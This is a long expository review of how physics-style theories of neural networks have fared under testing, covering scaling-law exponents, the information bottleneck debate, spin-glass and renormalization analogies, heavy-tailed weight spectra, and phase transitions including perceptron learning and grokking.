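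Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, reached a different result for a model that predicts each word from the previous one. The model's error depends on its width, the vocabulary size and how quickly word frequencies fall from common to rare words. Experiments on real text closely matched the calculated curves. The result doesn't refute the 1/m law for language models, because this model uses fixed random word representations and a squared-error loss, but it shows that the exponent for limited width can differ between texts.

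If the ℓ layers of a transformer make similar changes to its running list of numbers, with independent errors, averaging reduces the typical error by a factor of √ℓ. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of this error, so it falls as 1/ℓ. Alternatively, the layers could be small steps along one smooth path. In simulated networks of this kind, the loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ³ once they were well trained.

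Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, examined the layers of Pythia models to distinguish these possibilities. In a 410-million-parameter model, the middle layers changed 99.6% of tokens by similar small amounts. Deeper models made smaller changes per layer, and successive changes were only weakly correlated, which fits averaging better than a smooth path. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that why the layers behave so similarly remained unexplained.

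### Fixed exponents in old data

Liu and Gore compared their formula with losses from the existing Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer model families. They fixed the exponents at the theoretical values and fitted the coefficients. For Chinchilla and Farseer, they replaced training time with dataset size, assuming the two are proportional when a model sees each text only once. The curves matched the data well.

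Because the coefficients are adjustable, this match is only a test of the first grade. Fits that leave the exponents free are more informative, and Liu and Gore report these too:

| Models | Variable | Proposed exponent | Exponent when fitted freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 1/3 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | Dataset size | 1/3 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
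| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | Dataset size | 1/3 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer | Number of parameters | 1/3 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The exponents for time and data are close to one third. The width exponent is about two standard errors below 1, and the Farseer parameter exponent is more than three standard errors below one third. The depth estimate rules out an exponent of 3 but is too uncertain to confirm 1. The Pythia data are even weaker evidence about width and depth, because Liu and Gore fitted three constants to the final losses of only six models.

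They also left out data from poorly trained models, where they did not expect the formula to hold. For Farseer, they removed the 80 highest of 404 losses. They chose the cutoffs that gave the smallest uncertainty in the fitted coefficients, so the stated errors are probably too small. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size and found data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, averaging 0.41. The choice of formula therefore affects the fitted values more than the error bars indicate.

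The exponents come from theory rather than from these fits, but researchers had already published values near one third for the data exponent. The agreement is therefore a retrodiction, which is stronger evidence than an ordinary fit made afterwards but weaker than a forecast.

Some consequences of the formula are easier to check. A model of width m and depth ℓ has roughly 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters, the best ratio of width to depth is m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ), and the combined loss from width and depth then falls as the number of parameters to the power −1/3. If engineers also split computation optimally between model size and data, the reducible loss falls as computation to the power −1/6, so halving that loss takes 64 times as much computation. The Chinchilla and Farseer losses follow this rule closely. But Liu and Gore used the same losses for the earlier fits, so this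 mainly checks that the formula is consistent.

The hypothesis makes predictions about designs not used in the fits. If the three mechanisms still operate in a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network, the coefficients should change but the exponents should stay the same. Liu and Gore also predict that once a dataset is large and varied enough, additional training steps on reused text can replace new text. Controlled experiments on either prediction would be much better evidence than more fits to old runs.

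### Power laws without power-law data

The loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none, although many theories trace the power law in the loss to one in the data, such as in the frequencies of words. Barkeshli and colleagues showed this with a random network of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 links. They generated sequences, which contain no power laws, by moving repeatedly from a point to a randomly chosen neighbor. A two-layer transformer learned to predict the next point, and its reducible loss fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.75 in data and 1.03 in the number of parameters. For data, the mean squared error of the power-law fit was about 24 times smaller than that of an exponential fit.

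Simply counting how often each step occurs would give a data exponent of 1, so the transformer's exponent also reflects how it learns.

The parameter exponent fell as the researchers made the data more like language. It was 0.98 for sequences from a model that chooses each word from the previous word alone, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, and 0.50 for text from a two-layer one. The data exponent fell less, from 0.55 to 0.46.

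These results support Liu and Gore's claim that power laws can arise without power-law data, but they are evidence against universal exponents. The network always had two layers and grew only in width, so a universal width law cannot easily explain why the parameter exponent halved when only the data changed. Liu and Gore could reply that their mechanisms need large, well-trained models and sharply peaked predictions, and that these experiments may not meet those conditions.

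### Loss curves of the same shape

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* that the loss curves of transformers of different sizes nearly coincide throughout training once they are rescaled. They trained models with about 10 million to 80 million parameters on image data and chess games, each for the length of time that makes the best use of computation at its size. To rescale the curves, they subtracted the irreducible loss from each one, divided by the final reducible loss and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed.

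When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the agreement became even closer. For much of training, the rescaled curves of different models differed less than the original curves of one model trained from different random starts. Qiu and colleagues call this "supercollapse". Dividing by a run's final loss cancels the random error the run has already accumulated, leaving only the error it has yet to add, which is small when the learning rate is low. The remaining differences shrank according to the formula from the previous section's noise model.

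The coincidence of the curves does not favor any particular scaling exponent. Suppose the reducible loss is t^(−μ) + p^(−ν), where t is the amount of training data, p is the number of parameters and the units absorb the constants. The best use of computation requires μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν). After a fraction x of training, the rescaled loss is then

(rx^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1), where r = ν/μ

The formula no longer contains the model's size, whatever μ and ν are, but the shape of the common curve depends on both. An eighth of the way through training, the reducible loss is 1.5 times its final value if μ and ν are both one third, and 1.23 times if both are 0.185. The formula holds only for a constant learning rate, because lowering the rate changes the curve's shape.

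A theory of scaling should therefore explain why the loss splits neatly into one part that depends on training and another that depends on model size. The regularity can also help detect badly scaled learning rates. When Qiu and colleagues gave one type of network the same learning rate at every width instead of using μP, the curves separated, even at sizes where the final losses were almost identical.

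### Where the two theories conflict

Cagnetta and colleagues predict that the data exponent varies between texts, while Liu and Gore predict one third for all texts. Liu and Gore suggest that each prediction can hold at a different stage of training. In their account, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens early on, and the exponent depends on the data. Later the predictions concentrate on a few tokens, and the softmax slows learning to the rate given by the one-third law.

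The experiments also differed in what limited the models. Cagnetta and colleagues trained models on a fixed text, usually for 8 to 20 passes, so the amount of text was the main limit. The models that Liu and Gore analyzed mostly saw new text at every step, so data and training time grew together.

This only partly resolves the conflict. A model that reads a text once has no more evidence of distant correlations than one that reads it 20 times, so the limit on its reach should apply to both. If a loss has two parts, the slower-falling one eventually dominates. When the dataset grows a millionfold, a part with exponent one third shrinks by a factor of 100, but a part with exponent 0.141 shrinks by only a factor of 7. The text-dependent exponent should therefore appear late in training, whereas Liu and Gore expect it early.

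One possible explanation is that 0.141 and 0.185 are too low because they include the irreducible loss. Another is that large models learn long-range structure before correlations between pairs of tokens reveal it. Cagnetta and colleagues note that convolutional networks can do this on some artificial hierarchical data.

To decide between the theories, researchers could train one network design in a single pass over several artificial languages with different values of γ and β. They would choose languages whose irreducible loss they can calculate exactly, which removes the main uncertainty in the fit. Cagnetta's theory predicts that the reducible losses, plotted on logarithmic axes, will fall with different slopes, each given by γ/(2β), while Liu and Gore's predicts parallel lines with a slope of one third. Publishing the predicted slopes before training would make this a test of the fourth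 grade.

A further experiment could fix the training time τ and vary only the number of distinct training tokens, D. If the number of steps limits the loss, adding new text should stop helping once the text is varied enough, whereas if the model's reach is the limit, the loss should keep falling as D^(−γ/(2β)).

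## Physical analogies that failed a test or never faced one

The calculation of trainable depth was a good test of a theory because it specified a length to measure and the networks it applied to, and it could have been wrong. Several famous analogies between physics and neural networks initially lacked one or more of these features. Some later failed when researchers tested them, although the tests often produced useful measurements.

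### The information bottleneck

Mutual information measures how many bits one variable reveals about another:

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains once T is known. Suppose X is one of 4,096 equally likely inputs and T is the activity of a layer. I(X; T) is 12 bits if the activity identifies the input exactly, and zero if the activity is independent of the input.

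In 1999 Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed that a good representation T should keep what the input X reveals about the label Y and discard the rest. This means minimizing I(X; T) − βI(T; Y), where I is mutual information and β sets how much weight information about Y gets. The solution has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann distribution, with β in place of inverse temperature.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that ordinary training solves this problem in two phases. In a short fitting phase, each layer gains information about the labels. In a much longer compression phase, the layers lose information about the inputs. They attributed compression to gradient noise, which exceeds the average gradient once the training error is small and makes the weights diffuse. This diffusion, they argued, maximizes entropy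 among low-error solutions and so erases irrelevant details of the input. They believed that compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

Their main experiments used small networks with tanh units, 12 binary inputs and a yes-or-no label. To calculate how much information each layer held about the input and the label, they sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. On average over 50 random starts, the layers first gained information about the label and then lost information about the input. The change came at about 350 epochs, when noise began to dominate the gradient.

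### What the bins measured

These networks add no noise to their activity. Different inputs almost always produce different activity, so an exact calculation of the mutual information gives 12 bits throughout training. For continuous inputs, it is infinite. Any measured rise or fall therefore depends on the bins, which are not part of the network.

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) showed the effect with a single hidden unit whose activity is tanh(wx), where x is a Gaussian input. At w = 1, the activity spreads almost evenly over the 30 bins and carries about 4.9 bits. At w = 100, nearly 99% of inputs land in the two outermost bins and the activity carries just over 1 bit, so growing weights look like compression. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so its positive values spread over more bins as w grows, and the measured information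 rises.

Saxe and colleagues, who first presented this work in 2018, then tested the three main claims in full networks:

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Networks fit first and compress later | Replace tanh with ReLU | Information about the input only rose in the ReLU layers |
| Gradient noise causes compression | Use the full dataset at every step | Tanh networks compressed about as much as before |
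| Compression produces generalization | Compare compression with test error | Some tanh networks compressed but overfitted, and some linear networks generalized without compressing |

The full-batch experiment is the strongest evidence against the physical explanation because it removed the noise that was supposed to cause compression, and compression still occurred. The switch from training dominated by the gradient to training dominated by noise also occurred in networks that did not compress.

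The researchers did find a narrower kind of compression. When they gave a linear network 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones, its information about the useless inputs eventually fell. But this happened while the network was learning to use the useful ones, not in a later phase, and its total information about the input did not fall.

### The defense and the later measurements

The dispute began before the critique was published. According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) in *Information Bottleneck*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on a public review site that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and offered a ReLU network that did show two phases. Saxe and colleagues still found no such phases with two other estimators, but another group found them in the ReLU example with its own estimator.

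Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose units could take only a limited number of values, which made the mutual information finite and let them calculate it exactly instead of estimating it. In the original small network, the output layer always compressed. Among the hidden layers, only the last compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. The original observation was therefore not just an artifact of binning, but the critics were right that compression is not general.

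Saturation, the crowding of outputs at the limits of tanh, does not explain every case of compression either. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports compression in networks with several activation functions that do not saturate at both ends, measured using bins adapted to each network. Individual ReLU networks varied, and their average over 50 random starts showed no distinct phases.

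Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the binned calculation in the earlier experiments had been measuring clustering, in which inputs of the same class produce increasingly similar activity. They added noise inside the network to make the mutual information finite, and found that it falls as this clustering increases. The analogy therefore led researchers to a real change in how networks represent data, although clustering can be measured directly without information theory.

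Even the link between clustering and information has exceptions. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) compared about 500 trained models of eight designs in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*. Low mutual information did not reliably mean tight clusters, because strong noise can also hide the input. Under some training settings, the usual relation between mutual information and clustering reversed.

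Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, tested the claim about generalization in 375 small networks whose fully connected hidden units output only 0 or 1. They mostly restricted the analysis to layers of at most ten units, because the information estimates become unreliable in wider layers. A layer of 20 binary units has about a million possible states, far more than the 10,000 test images can sample. Most of the networks compressed, but the rank correlation between the information left at the end of training and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the task and design. A negative value means that more compressed networks were more accurate. A layer can lose information because it has discarded irrelevant detail or because it has failed to learn the task, and measuring the total number of bits does not show which happened.

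### Redefining the bottleneck

Some defenders of the information bottleneck theory measured a different quantity. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) replaced the usual measure of complexity with one based on synergy, the information that inputs provide only in combination. For example, neither of two random bits reveals whether they are equal, but together they do. Compression appeared under the new measure with five activation functions, including ReLU, but under the standard measure only with tanh. This result can't confirm the original claim, which concerned a different quantity, though the new measure may describe learning better. The paper also still used binning.

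The most ambitious defense, *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), concerns language models. Conklin and colleagues assigned each internal representation to a set of random directions and used these assignments to estimate the representations' information about nearby input and output tokens. The estimates followed the two phases during the training of OLMo2 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the second phase did not bring the representations closer to the theoretical optimum. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum size to compress complex data, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

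Conklin and colleagues also compared benchmark scores with the ratio of output information to input information across 47 language models. The correlation was 0.52, so the ratio may help compare models, but this doesn't establish that compression causes good performance. They don't claim to measure the true entropy of the representations. Their method is a smoothed form of binning, so, given Goldfeld's finding, it may mainly track geometry. To revive the original theory, someone would need to predict when compression begins and how much it reduces test error, then change compression while holding other causes fixed.

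### The loss surface as a spin glass

In a spin glass, random forces between magnetic atoms create an energy landscape with a huge number of low points. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) used this landscape to explain why large networks trained from different random starts usually perform about equally well.

They began with an exact description of a ReLU network. Its output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along the way, provided that every unit on the path is active. With H layers of weights, every term contains a product of H weights. The energy of a spherical H-spin glass has the same form:

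L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X_{i₁…i_H} w_{i₁} ⋯ w_{i_H}

Here Λ is the number of distinct weights, the sum runs over all combinations of H of them, and the X's are independent Gaussian random numbers. The squares of the weights must add up to Λ.

To get from one formula to the other, Choromanska and colleagues assumed that every path has its own independent input, and that paths switch on and off independently with the same probability. They also assumed that many weights are redundant, and that the distinct ones appear about equally often across the network. The first assumption is strong. In a network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output, each input feeds 10,000 paths, but the model treats it as 10,000 independent inputs. Choromanska and colleagues called some of their assumptions "possibly unrealistic".

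Under these assumptions, known results on spin glasses imply that the lowest minima lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum. The number of minima outside the band falls exponentially as the network grows. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent reaches this band and that the minima there perform about equally well on test data. They also proved that finding the global minimum is harder in larger networks, but argued that this hardly matters because the global minimum often overfits.

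Their simulations of real networks showed similar behavior, with poor minima becoming rarer as networks grew. This match was qualitative, practitioners had already noticed the pattern, and other landscapes could produce it too. For example, a large network might have no bad minima at all.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, made a sharper comparison by measuring how the weights move. When physicists suddenly cool a glass, its motion becomes slower the longer they wait, a behavior called aging. To detect it, they measure how far the system moves between a waiting time t_w and a later time t_w + t. For a network with M weights, the corresponding quantity is

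Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/M) Σᵢ (wᵢ(t_w) − wᵢ(t_w + t))²

If the curve of Δ against t depends on t_w, the system is still aging. If it doesn't, the motion has become steady.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues applied this measure to four networks, from a model with one hidden layer to an 18-layer residual network, on standard image datasets. After an initial plateau, the loss fell slowly and the weights showed aging, as in a three-spin glass. In both the networks and the glass, the slowdown seemed to come from a growing number of nearly flat directions, not from high barriers.

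In the end, the networks reached the lowest possible training loss, stopped aging and drifted along the bottom of the landscape, whereas the spin glass stayed trapped in wide minima well above its lowest energy. A spin glass with as many variables as these networks have weights would need an exponentially long time to reach a lower energy. The two landscapes must therefore have different statistics. Ordinary training took these networks to the global minimum, which also counts against the claim that it is practically out of reach for large networks.

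The analogy held up better for networks with too few parameters to fit their data easily, which showed typical glassy behavior. This suggests that the analogy applies within a range that the original mapping did not specify. The measure of aging remains useful whether or not a network is a glass.

Other researchers tried to relax or extend the mapping. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) connects residual networks to a spin glass with several kinds of interaction. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, removed the restriction to ReLU and reported both strengths and weaknesses of the approach. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work uses spin glasses as tractable settings for studying gradient descent in many dimensions and no longer derives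 explicit links to real networks.

Canatar and colleagues applied spin-glass mathematics more successfully in their theory of kernel regression. They started from the actual learning rule and the measured statistics of the data, whereas the landscape mapping replaced the data with independent random numbers.

### Layers as renormalization steps

Renormalization is a way to study a material at increasingly coarse scales. A physicist might replace each small block of spins in a magnet with one average spin, work out the forces between the blocks, and repeat. Most details drop out, leaving a few properties that matter at large scales. Deep networks seem to do something similar when early layers detect edges and later ones detect whole objects.

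In 2014 Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab made this comparison exact for restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of network that learns the probability distribution of its data. Such a machine assigns an energy E(v, h) to each combination of visible units v, which hold the data, and hidden units h. In a renormalization scheme devised by Leo Kadanoff, a function T(v, h) couples the original spins, with energy H(v), to the coarse ones. The energy H′(h) of the coarse spins then follows from

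e^(−H′(h)) = Σ_v e^(T(v, h) − H(v))

If T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h), then H′ is exactly the energy of the machine's hidden units. Mehta and Schwab also trained a stack of these machines on a simulated two-dimensional magnet, and the hidden units came to represent local blocks of spins.

The identity holds for any weights, including random ones. Training adds only the condition that the machine reproduce the distribution of its data. The mapping therefore does not predict which features a network will learn, how fast it will learn them or how well it will generalize.

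Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick objected that renormalization corresponds to supervised learning, because a physicist decides beforehand which large-scale properties to keep, whereas Boltzmann machines learn without labels. An early version of their paper also offered a counterexample to the mapping. Schwab and Mehta replied that the counterexample misunderstood Kadanoff's procedure and was compatible with their result. The mapping can be mathematically correct despite this objection, but that doesn't make it a prediction about training.

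In 2018, Satoshi Iso and colleagues trained a Boltzmann machine on magnet configurations at many temperatures, then passed configurations through it repeatedly to compare the process with renormalization. The temperature of the configurations moved toward the critical value, at which the magnet loses its order, whereas under renormalization it moves away. This result counts against a general equivalence between the two processes, although repeated passes through one machine differ from successive layers of a deep network.

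Physicists have had more success using neural networks to study physics. Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel trained networks to find good coarse descriptions of physical systems, which is useful but doesn't explain how networks train. The closest working analogue for networks themselves is the layer-by-layer calculation behind the limit on trainable depth, which also follows a few quantities through repeated steps toward a fixed point.

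### Heavy tails in trained weights

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney started from measurements of trained networks. For a layer's weight matrix W, they calculated the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which show how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns. If the weights are independent random numbers with limited variance, random matrix theory predicts a distribution with a sharp upper edge. In many well-trained networks they instead found a long tail of large eigenvalues, with density roughly proportional to

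λ^(−α)

Raising the threshold λ tenfold leaves a tenth as many eigenvalues above it when α = 2, and a thousandth as many when α = 4. Martin and Mahoney interpret the tail as a sign that training has built correlations into the weights, and call the process heavy-tailed self-regularization. They predict that layers with a smaller α, down to about 2, generalize better.

This hypothesis uses a quantity that anyone can calculate from a model's weights, without the training or test data. In 2021 Martin, Mahoney and a colleague compared hundreds of published models and found that measures based on α tracked differences in quality within families of related models and could help identify poorly trained models. This finding is useful, but a correlation with quality does not test the proposed physical mechanism.

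Martin and Christopher Hinrichs tried to supply a derivation in 2025 with SETOL (Semi-Empirical Theory of Learning), which uses statistical mechanics to calculate a layer's quality from its measured eigenvalues. SETOL adds a second condition for ideal learning, that the suitably normalized eigenvalues in the tail should multiply to 1. Testing this condition does not require fitting a power law, and in the best layers it should hold when α is close to 2. The two measures agreed well in a small three-layer network and in large published ones.

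Agreement between them checks the theory's consistency, but both come from the same eigenvalues. The theory also takes the spectrum as an input, so it does not predict a training run's α from the data and learning rate.

Martin and Mahoney tested α on models from a contest to predict generalization, which other researchers had trained. α worked well among networks of the same depth when regularization settings varied, but could do poorly when they pooled networks of different depths. Measures of the overall size of the weights showed the opposite pattern. α is therefore not a universal measure of model quality.

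In independent work, Zhichao Wang and colleagues found that the same two-layer network could keep its initial spectrum, develop a few outliers or grow a heavy tail, depending on how they trained it. The heavy tail accompanied feature learning in their experiments, which supports part of Martin and Mahoney's account. But the results don't show whether α itself matters or only reflects the choice of optimizer and learning rate.

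Mahoney and other colleagues have used α to give different layers different learning rates and reported better test accuracy. That makes α a practical diagnostic, but the learning rates could be better balanced for some reason other than the one the theory gives. A stricter test would hold the network design, the data and the training loss constant, move α above and below 2 by several methods, and check whether test error is lowest near 2 each time.

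## Phase transitions and which of them were predicted

Researchers often call a sudden change in a neural network a phase transition, such as when a small network starts to generalize late in training or a language model gains an ability that smaller models lack. Physicists define the term strictly enough to test such claims. Few of these changes meet the definition, and theorists calculated only some of those in advance.

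### What physics requires

As a magnet warms, its magnetization shrinks, then vanishes at a critical temperature. Temperature is the control variable, and magnetization is the order parameter, the measured quantity whose change marks the transition. A magnet of only a few atoms loses its magnetization gradually. With more atoms, the change happens over a narrower range of temperatures, but it would be perfectly sharp only in an infinite magnet. *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) notes that a finite system therefore has no true phase transition, only a "pseudo-critical point" where fluctuations are largest. Physicists use a method called finite-size scaling to study how this point moves and how the change sharpens as the system grows.

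A steep curve at a single size is therefore weak evidence of a phase transition. Suppose an order parameter rises mostly as the control variable goes from 0.30 to 0.50. If doubling the system's size narrows this range to 0.35–0.45, and doubling it again narrows it to 0.375–0.425, the change may be a phase transition. If the range stays 0.2 wide at every size, physicists call the change a crossover.

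At a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps and two states can coexist, as ice and water do at 0 °C. At a continuous transition there is no jump, but the susceptibility, a measure of the order parameter's fluctuations, grows without limit as the system gets larger.

These definitions describe systems in equilibrium, whereas a training curve follows one system over time. Pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C and then freeze within seconds. The phase transition is at 0 °C, where ice becomes the stable state, but a particular sample freezes only once a crystal starts to form. A theory that predicts the transition temperature therefore does not automatically predict when a sample will freeze. The stepwise drops in loss near saddle points follow from a network's equations of motion and do not require a phase transition.

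### The jump in the binary perceptron

The clearest success concerns a perceptron whose weights are all +1 or −1. A perceptron is a single unit that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its N inputs. A student perceptron is trained to match a teacher of the same kind, using αN random examples labeled by the teacher. The control variable is α, the number of examples per weight. The order parameter is the overlap R between student and teacher, which is 1 if all their weights agree and 0 if half of them do.

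The theory weighs the number of possible students against the errors they make. The number of students with overlap R is about e^(N s(R)), where s is the entropy per weight:

s(R) = ln 2 − ½[(1 + R) ln(1 + R) + (1 − R) ln(1 − R)]

Such a student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction of inputs

ε(R) = arccos(R)/π

Each example therefore eliminates a fraction ε of these students, and the expected number that fit all the examples is about

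exp(N[s(R) + α ln(1 − ε(R))])

At R = 0.7, for instance, a student has 15% of its weights wrong and gets 25% of new inputs wrong. If N = 1,000, the expected number of such students that get every training example right is about e^131 for 1,000 examples, but about e^(−15), effectively zero, for 1,500.

Students closer to the teacher disappear sooner, because changing 1% of the weights changes 6.4% of the answers and there are relatively few ways to choose which weights to change. By this count, students with 1% of their weights wrong disappear at α ≈ 0.85, and those with 15% wrong at α ≈ 1.45. When the last of the less accurate students disappear, the nearly correct ones are already gone, so the error falls straight to zero.

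By contrast, the error declines smoothly as examples accumulate when the weights are continuous, because a student can be arbitrarily close to the teacher. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) shows that the entropy then falls roughly as ln ε for small errors. Balancing ln ε against αε gives an error of about 1/α.

The expected number of surviving students puts the jump too late, because a few unusual datasets with many survivors inflate the average. In 1990, Géza Györgyi and, separately, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, analyzed the transition using statistical mechanics. For typical datasets, the replica method puts it at about 1.245 examples per weight. Below that value, exponentially many students fit the examples, and above it only the teacher does (*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, 2025).

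Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, describes very noisy training, in which the student settles where αβε(R) − s(R) is lowest, with β as the inverse of the noise temperature. Perfect agreement is always a local minimum, but below αβ ≈ 1.69 a minimum at a lower overlap is deeper, so the student settles there. At 1.69 the formula gives a drop in error from about 30% to zero. Between 1.69 and 2.08 the student can still remain stuck at the lower-overlap minimum, which disappears above 2.08.

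Mathematicians confirmed the jump in stages. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Baum and Lyuu, 1991) proved that 2.0821 examples per weight are enough. *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Lyuu and Rivin) then showed that the expected number of wrong students vanishes above 1.448. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) proved the replica formula for a broad class of models and put the jump at about 1.249.

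Barbier and colleagues also showed that this result is far from a theory of training. The best efficient algorithm they knew of learns the teacher only above 1.493 examples per weight. Between the theoretical threshold and 1.493, the examples contain enough information, but nobody knew an efficient way to extract it. The gap was wider for a rule whose output depends on whether the size of the weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Perfect generalization is possible from one example per weight, but the same algorithm needs 1.566. An ordinary network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, even with considerably more data.

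Theorists calculated the perceptron's transition without fitting anything, and others later proved the result. This is still a second-grade success by the grades in the first section, because the proof concerns the same simplified model. *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines* (Schwarze and Hertz, 1993) calculated similar sudden transitions for networks whose many hidden units vote on the answer, with continuous as well as binary weights.

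### Theories of grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2022 in small networks trained on arithmetic. A typical task is addition modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The network trains on some of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers, and it suddenly gets the others right long after it has learned the training pairs.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, explained generalization by the way a network arranges numbers internally. In their toy setting each number has a trainable vector, and the network sees only the sum of the two vectors. Because 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same answer, training pushes the vectors toward positions where

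E₁ + E₄ = E₂ + E₃

When enough of these relations hold, the vectors are evenly spaced and the network also gets unseen sums right. Too few training examples give too few relations to fix the arrangement, so the theory predicts a minimum dataset size and how quickly the structure forms above it. In the toy setting, it correctly described the training dynamics and the effect of dataset size, which counts as a test of the second grade. For larger networks, however, Liu and colleagues found the four regions of the paper's "phase diagrams" by experiment. The diagrams map which settings led to prompt generalization, grokking, memorization or no learning.

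Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, proposed that grokking is a phase transition in the strict sense. Their theory has two competing minima, one where the network memorizes and one where it generalizes. As conditions change, the second becomes more stable, as ice does when water cools. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), simulations by Rubin and colleagues also showed hysteresis and mixed states, both signs of a first-order transition. These simulations again test the theory on simplified networks. Knowing which minimum is more stable is also not enough to predict how long training takes to reach it, and that delay is the most striking feature of grokking.

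Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that the delay in generalization arises because a network first fits the training data with its initial features, much as kernel regression would, and only later learns features that generalize. For the delay to occur, the network must start in the lazy regime, and the leading modes of its initial kernel must match the labels poorly. The dataset must be large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that test loss follows training loss.

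This theory predicts that pushing a network out of the lazy regime from the start will remove the delay. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) reports that Kumar and colleagues removed the delay in various settings with methods such as starting with smaller weights, shrinking the network's output and enlarging the targets. The theory predicted the direction of the effect but not the number of steps saved.

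The interventions do not isolate one cause, because changing the initial weights also changes their total size, which other researchers had proposed as the key variable. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that weight size and grokking are often correlated, but the causal link remains unclear. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), the switch to generalization tends to come much later and less sharply without weight decay. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) found grokking in Gaussian processes, a statistical method related to kernel regression. This result is harder for theories based on feature learning to explain, because Gaussian processes have no hidden units to reorganize.

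A theory from outside physics has made some of the most distinctive predictions. In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues argued that memorizing requires larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the weights needed for a general rule stay the same size. Weight decay should therefore favor the rule above a critical dataset size and memorization below it. They predicted that a network that had grokked would stop generalizing if it continued training on too few examples, and that networks trained near the critical size would show delayed and only partial generalization. Both effects appeared in their experiments, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Nobody had been trying to explain either effect beforehand, and the first was tested by an intervention, reducing the training data of a network that had already grokked.

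### Tests that vary the size of the problem

None of these results shows whether grokking sharpens with size. In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022), Žunkovič and Ilievski derived exact critical exponents and the distribution of grokking times, but only for two specially constructed models. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied the physicists' procedure to a transformer learning modular addition.

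The experiment used the modulus p as the system size, kept the network fixed, and varied the fraction f of all pairs that were in the training set. The order parameter, m, was the logarithm of the ratio between how much the network's internal activity varied along its five strongest directions and how much it varied along all the others. Since m was measured at the end of training, the experiment concerned the effect of the amount of data, not the moment of grokking.

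The rise in m became steeper as p increased. The researchers then calculated, over 50 training runs for each setting, the quantity

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets denote averages. Near a phase transition, the curves of U against f for different sizes should cross at the same point. They crossed near f = 0.39 for 13 values of p from 53 to 251. In a finer study of six values up to 397, they crossed near 0.42 and lay closer together. The peak in the fluctuations of m also fitted a power law in p better than a curve that levels off, as it would in a crossover.

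This is the best evidence that grokking involves a phase transition in the amount of data, but p varied by less than a factor of ten, and the researchers compared the power law with only one kind of crossover. The network's width stayed at 128, so its limited capacity could change the behavior at much larger p. The estimated crossing also differed between the two studies by more than it varied within the second. Bi and colleagues estimated the crossing from their data, and no theory had predicted its value for these transformers.

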